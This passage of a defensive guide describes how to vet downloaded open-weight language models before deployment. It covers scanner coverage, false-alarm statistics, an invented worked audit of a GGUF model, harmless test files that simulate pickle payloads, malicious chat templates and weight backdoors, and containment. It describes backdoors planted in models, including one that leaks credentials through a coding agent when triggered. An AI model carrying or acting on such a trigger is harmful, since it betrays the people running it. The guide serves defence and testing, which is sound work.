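Even a scan that returns 0 can cover less than the team expects. Users can exclude individual scanners, and some scanners need optional packages. ModelAudit runs on Python 3.13, but the package for ONNX files installs only on Python 3.10 to 3.12, so upgrading Python on the scanning machine could remove some checks. The command `modelaudit doctor --show-failed` lists the unavailable scanners, and the gate can run it before each scan.

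ModelAudit also reports when it has read only part of a file or reached a limit on its analysis. It cannot open RAR archives, so it treats them as failures instead of skipping them, which security engineers call failing closed. A strict mode scans all file types and counts warnings as failures. The gate should use this mode and compare the files in the scan report with its own list of downloads.

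A file should not stay on hold indefinitely because of a scanner error. The team can rerun the scan with more time or memory, update the scanner, or look for the same weights in a supported format. If none of this works, the team should reject the file.

### Scanning the file that production will load

Each verdict should apply to one digest, computed from the exact file the production machines will load. Converting, merging or quantizing a model creates a new file, and the old file's verdict does not apply to it.

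The team has to allow for accidental changes as well as the attacks that take effect only after quantization. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in safeguards without reducing its performance on ordinary tasks, so the team might not detect the change with its usual benchmarks.

Opening a malicious pickle to convert it can run the payload, so the gate should run the static checks on the downloaded file first, then the full set of checks on the converted or quantized file.

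ModelAudit can scan a model directly from Hugging Face or cloud storage, and can optionally delete each downloaded file after scanning it. This is convenient for a first look, but the team would have to download the model again to use it, and the publisher might have changed it in the meantime. The gate should therefore always scan its own quarantined copy.

### How many alarms will be false

Suppose that five of 226,310 model files are malicious, and that a check catches 88% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The expected numbers of alarms are:

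- true alarms: 5 × 0.88 = 4.4
- false alarms: 226,305 × 0.01 ≈ 2,263

A flag raises the chance that a file is malicious from about one in 45,000 to about one in 515. But if the gate automatically rejected every flagged file, almost all the files it rejected would be clean.

In general, the probability that a flagged file is malicious is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of files that are malicious, s is the share of those that the check catches, and f is the false positive rate. With s at 88%, the results are:

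| Malicious files | Probability after an alarm, f = 1% | Probability after an alarm, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 226,310 | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |

These figures are only illustrations. Nobody knows how common weight backdoors are in public models. Düzgün also found five malicious models, but that scan looked for malicious templates and hidden data, so it can't be used to estimate how common weight backdoors are. The 88% is close to the detection rate of Microsoft's trigger scanner, which its developers measured on backdoors with fixed responses.

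A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, about 3.9 malicious files and 23 clean ones will fail both checks, so about one in seven of those files is malicious. In practice the mistakes are often related. For example, a merged model with unusual weights may fail several weight tests for the same harmless reason. A reviewer who reproduces the harmful behaviour provides much better confirmation than another anomaly score.

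A single organisation has far fewer alarms to review than a public hub. If it receives 200 models a year, a false positive rate of 1% produces about two false alarms. At the frequency in the example, it would receive a malicious file less than once in 200 years. Two reviews a year take little work, but the reviewers may never see a real attack and could come to assume that every alarm is false.

### What a small test supports

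Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but this does not mean that its false positive rate is zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms among n clean models is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 13, f is about 21%, so an organisation that receives 200 clean models a year could have between 0 and about 41 false alarms. The table shows how many clean models a test must scan without a false alarm to support a limit below 21%.

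| Clean models tested, none flagged | Highest false positive rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 13 | 21% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

One false alarm among 59 models raises the limit from 5% to about 8%.

The scanner missed 5 of 41 backdoored models, or 12%, but with so few models tested, the true miss rate could be as high as about 24%.

These limits also assume that the test models are independent and resemble the ones the gate will receive. Fifty-nine fine-tunes of one base model by one publisher are likely to share quirks, so they provide less evidence than 59 models from different sources.

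### One model from download to verdict

The following model is invented. A legal department wants to summarise contracts with contract-notes-7b, a fine-tune of Llama-2-7B that a small publisher offers as a 4-bit GGUF file. The model will run in llama.cpp without tools or a network connection. The gate keeps this record:

| Step | Finding | Evidence recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Contract summaries, no tools | Requester, purpose and date | Continue |
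| Download | One 3.8 GB GGUF file and a model card | Full commit hash, digest of each file | Continue |
| Provenance | No signature, and no digest on the publisher's website | Where the team looked, and when | Record as an open risk |
| File types | No pickles or custom code | File list, antivirus result and version | Pass |
| Structure | The file ends where it should, and the padding is all zeros | Calculated and actual length | Pass |
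| Tensors | All 291 have the expected names and shapes | Tensor list, digest of each tensor | Pass |
| Chat template | Seven lines differ from the official one | Line-by-line comparison | Hold |
| Rebuild | New file with the official template and the same 291 tensor digests | New file digest, link to the download | Repeat the checks on the new file: pass |
| Lineage | Cosine similarity of 0.99 to Llama-2-7B | Score, digest of the reference model | Pass |
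| Weight difference | Changes in every layer, but no word stands out | Scores and clean models used | Record |
| Isolated run | One phrase makes the answers unusually similar | Prompts, answers and settings | Hold |
| Second review | The official Llama model reacts to the phrase in the same way | Both sets of answers, reviewer's name | Pass |

The first hold concerns seven lines added to the template, which insert today's date and ask for answers in plain English. The reviewer finds nothing malicious in them. But the model summarises 20 sample contracts equally well with the official template, so the team uses that instead and avoids maintaining another approved version. Replacing the template changes the file's digest, so the gate repeats the earlier checks.

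The second hold comes from the trigger search. Putting "time is of the essence" before 24 simple questions changes the similarity score of the answers by 0.56, just above the threshold of 0.5. The reviewer finds that most of the answers begin with a remark about urgency and that they are harmless. With the official model the score changes by 0.53, so the fine-tune probably did not introduce the effect.

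The verdict reads: "The model is admitted for contract summaries, without tools, until June 1, 2027. The checks found none of the patterns they test for. Risks remain open because the model is unsigned, its origin is unconfirmed, and the trigger search covered only fixed responses." The gate signs this record together with the digest of the rebuilt file. If another department wants to use the model in an agent that sends email, that department must make a new request, because nobody has tested the model's tool calls.

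### Testing the gate with harmless files

The team should regularly submit files with known faults and check that the gate reaches the right verdict. None of these files needs to do any damage:

| Threat or fault | Test file | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Load-time payload | A pickle that creates an empty file, both alone and inside a PyTorch archive | Reject |
| Custom code | A configuration that names a Python file, which writes one line to a log | Hold |
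| Hidden data | A GGUF file with random bytes after the last tensor | Hold |
| Malicious chat template | The official template, plus a condition that adds "end with the word teapot" when the user types a made-up word | Hold |
| Extra tensor | A clean model with one unused tensor | Hold |
| Weight backdoor | A small fine-tune that answers "teapot" to a made-up phrase | Hold after the isolated run |
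| Scanner failure | A clean file, with somebody stopping the scanner halfway through | Hold |
| Change after admission | An admitted model with one byte altered in storage | Production refuses to load it |

The team should make several backdoored models to test the gate. Some should give a fixed response when triggered and others a varied one, and the share of poisoned training data should differ between models. The gate will probably miss some of them, and those misses show which kinds of backdoor the other safeguards have to cover.

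The test's organisers should submit some of the test files through the normal request process without warning the reviewers. This tests both the software and the reviewers, and gives the reviewers practice with true alarms. The files need a label that only the organisers can see, so that they can remove any file that gets through.

Clean models are equally important. They should come from the families that staff request and include quantized models, merges and fine-tunes with added tokens, since these often cause false alarms. The team can use some of them to set thresholds but should keep the rest aside to measure the false positive rate. The rate will look too low if the team measures it on the same models it used to choose the thresholds.

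Both collections need updating as new attacks appear. Markovic describes BadEngram, an attack in which researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a lasting backdoor through small changes to a model's built-in memory. A team that admits models with such a memory should add a harmless example to its tests.

### When to scan again

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) proposes scanning AI systems at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals that each organisation chooses according to risk. The proposal comes from a draft on predictive AI, but the schedule suits language models just as well.

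A change in the gate's rules is another reason to scan. After finding the malicious GGUF models, Düzgün published file indicators and rules for malware scanners. A team can apply these to every model in its store, including those that passed an antivirus scan before anyone knew about the attack.

The team should try new rules on its test files and clean models first, because a faulty rule could put every admitted model on hold at once. ModelAudit caches scan results by default, so the team should turn caching off for rescans so that it examines each file afresh.

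### Signs of a failing gate

A gate can keep running long after it has stopped protecting anyone. These are some of the warning signs:

- **Reviewers routinely override one of the checks.** It may be too sensitive, or they may have stopped reading its reports.
- **The gate never holds anything.** A check with a false positive rate of 1% would pass 300 clean models in a row only about 5% of the time, so a long silence may mean that the check has stopped working.
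- **Production runs models that are missing from the registry.** Staff have found a way around the gate, perhaps because it takes too long.
- **Exceptions have no end date.** A pickle that the team allowed for one urgent project may still be in use years later.
- **Scan reports list fewer files than the gate downloaded.** The scanner may be skipping a format that publishers have started to use.

The team can track most of these automatically. If staff bypass the gate because of delays, offering a good selection of approved models they can use the same day will probably help more than punishing them.

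### Limiting the damage from a backdoor that gets through

An attacker needs few resources to plant a backdoor. In an experiment that Markovic describes, the security company ProjectDiscovery planted one using a small, freely available model, public training data and rented hardware. When the researchers ran the backdoored model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, the trigger made it leak the project's credentials. They wrote that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a model.

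The attack would have achieved much less if the agent had not had access to the credentials. An admitted model should therefore have only the permissions its task requires. NIST suggests giving each service that runs a model its own identity and restricting that identity to particular datasets, models and computing resources. For a coding agent, this could mean access to one repository, a short-lived password and a list of permitted network addresses. Sending money, deleting data or publishing code should need a person's approval.

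Monitoring should focus on the model's actions. A contract summariser that requests a network connection is suspicious even if its answers look normal. Separate software should check and record tool calls before they run, as in the monitor that Pallakonda and colleagues tested. The logs should include the model's digest and the prompt, because investigators will need the prompt to find the trigger. Since prompts can contain private information, the team should restrict access to the logs and delete them after a fixed period.

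The team also needs a quick way to withdraw a model:

1. Block its digest, so that no server can load it again.
2. Use the registry to find every running copy and every model derived from it.
3. Stop those copies and switch to a previously admitted model.
4. Replace any passwords and keys that the model could reach.
5. Keep the file and the logs for investigators.

The team should practise this with a harmless model and time it. A drill may reveal, for example, that the registry doesn't link a fine-tune to its parent, or that nobody has kept the previous model.

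### The state of official guidance

NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI but has not yet published finished guidance. It planned to release the first public drafts by the quarter that ended in June 2026 and to complete the series in 2027. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, last updated on October 20, lists only a concept paper and the January outline that contains the scanning schedule.

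NIST renamed the project in October because an executive order requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". When looking for new guidance, it helps to search for both terms.

The outline's examples are forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants, and NIST plans a separate volume on generative AI. The outline says organisations should not deploy models that fail their own quality metrics, which supports having a gate but leaves the choice of tests to the organisation. It also lists provenance and component authenticity as controls NIST may add, but does not yet explain how to apply them to a model file.

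NIST's draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) covers AI supply chains and warns that vulnerabilities in AI tend to be harder to identify and verify than those in other computer systems. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and the defences against them, and it is accepting comments on the draft until December 18.

The Microsoft and NVIDIA paper's advice on signatures and unsigned models is easier to turn into rules, though the paper is not official guidance. It also sorts the risks of open-weight models into 30 types, which a team can use to look for gaps in its tests. An organisation that follows NIST's controls can link each of the gate's records to the relevant control now, for example by filing signature results under provenance. It can then revise the links when the final documents appear.
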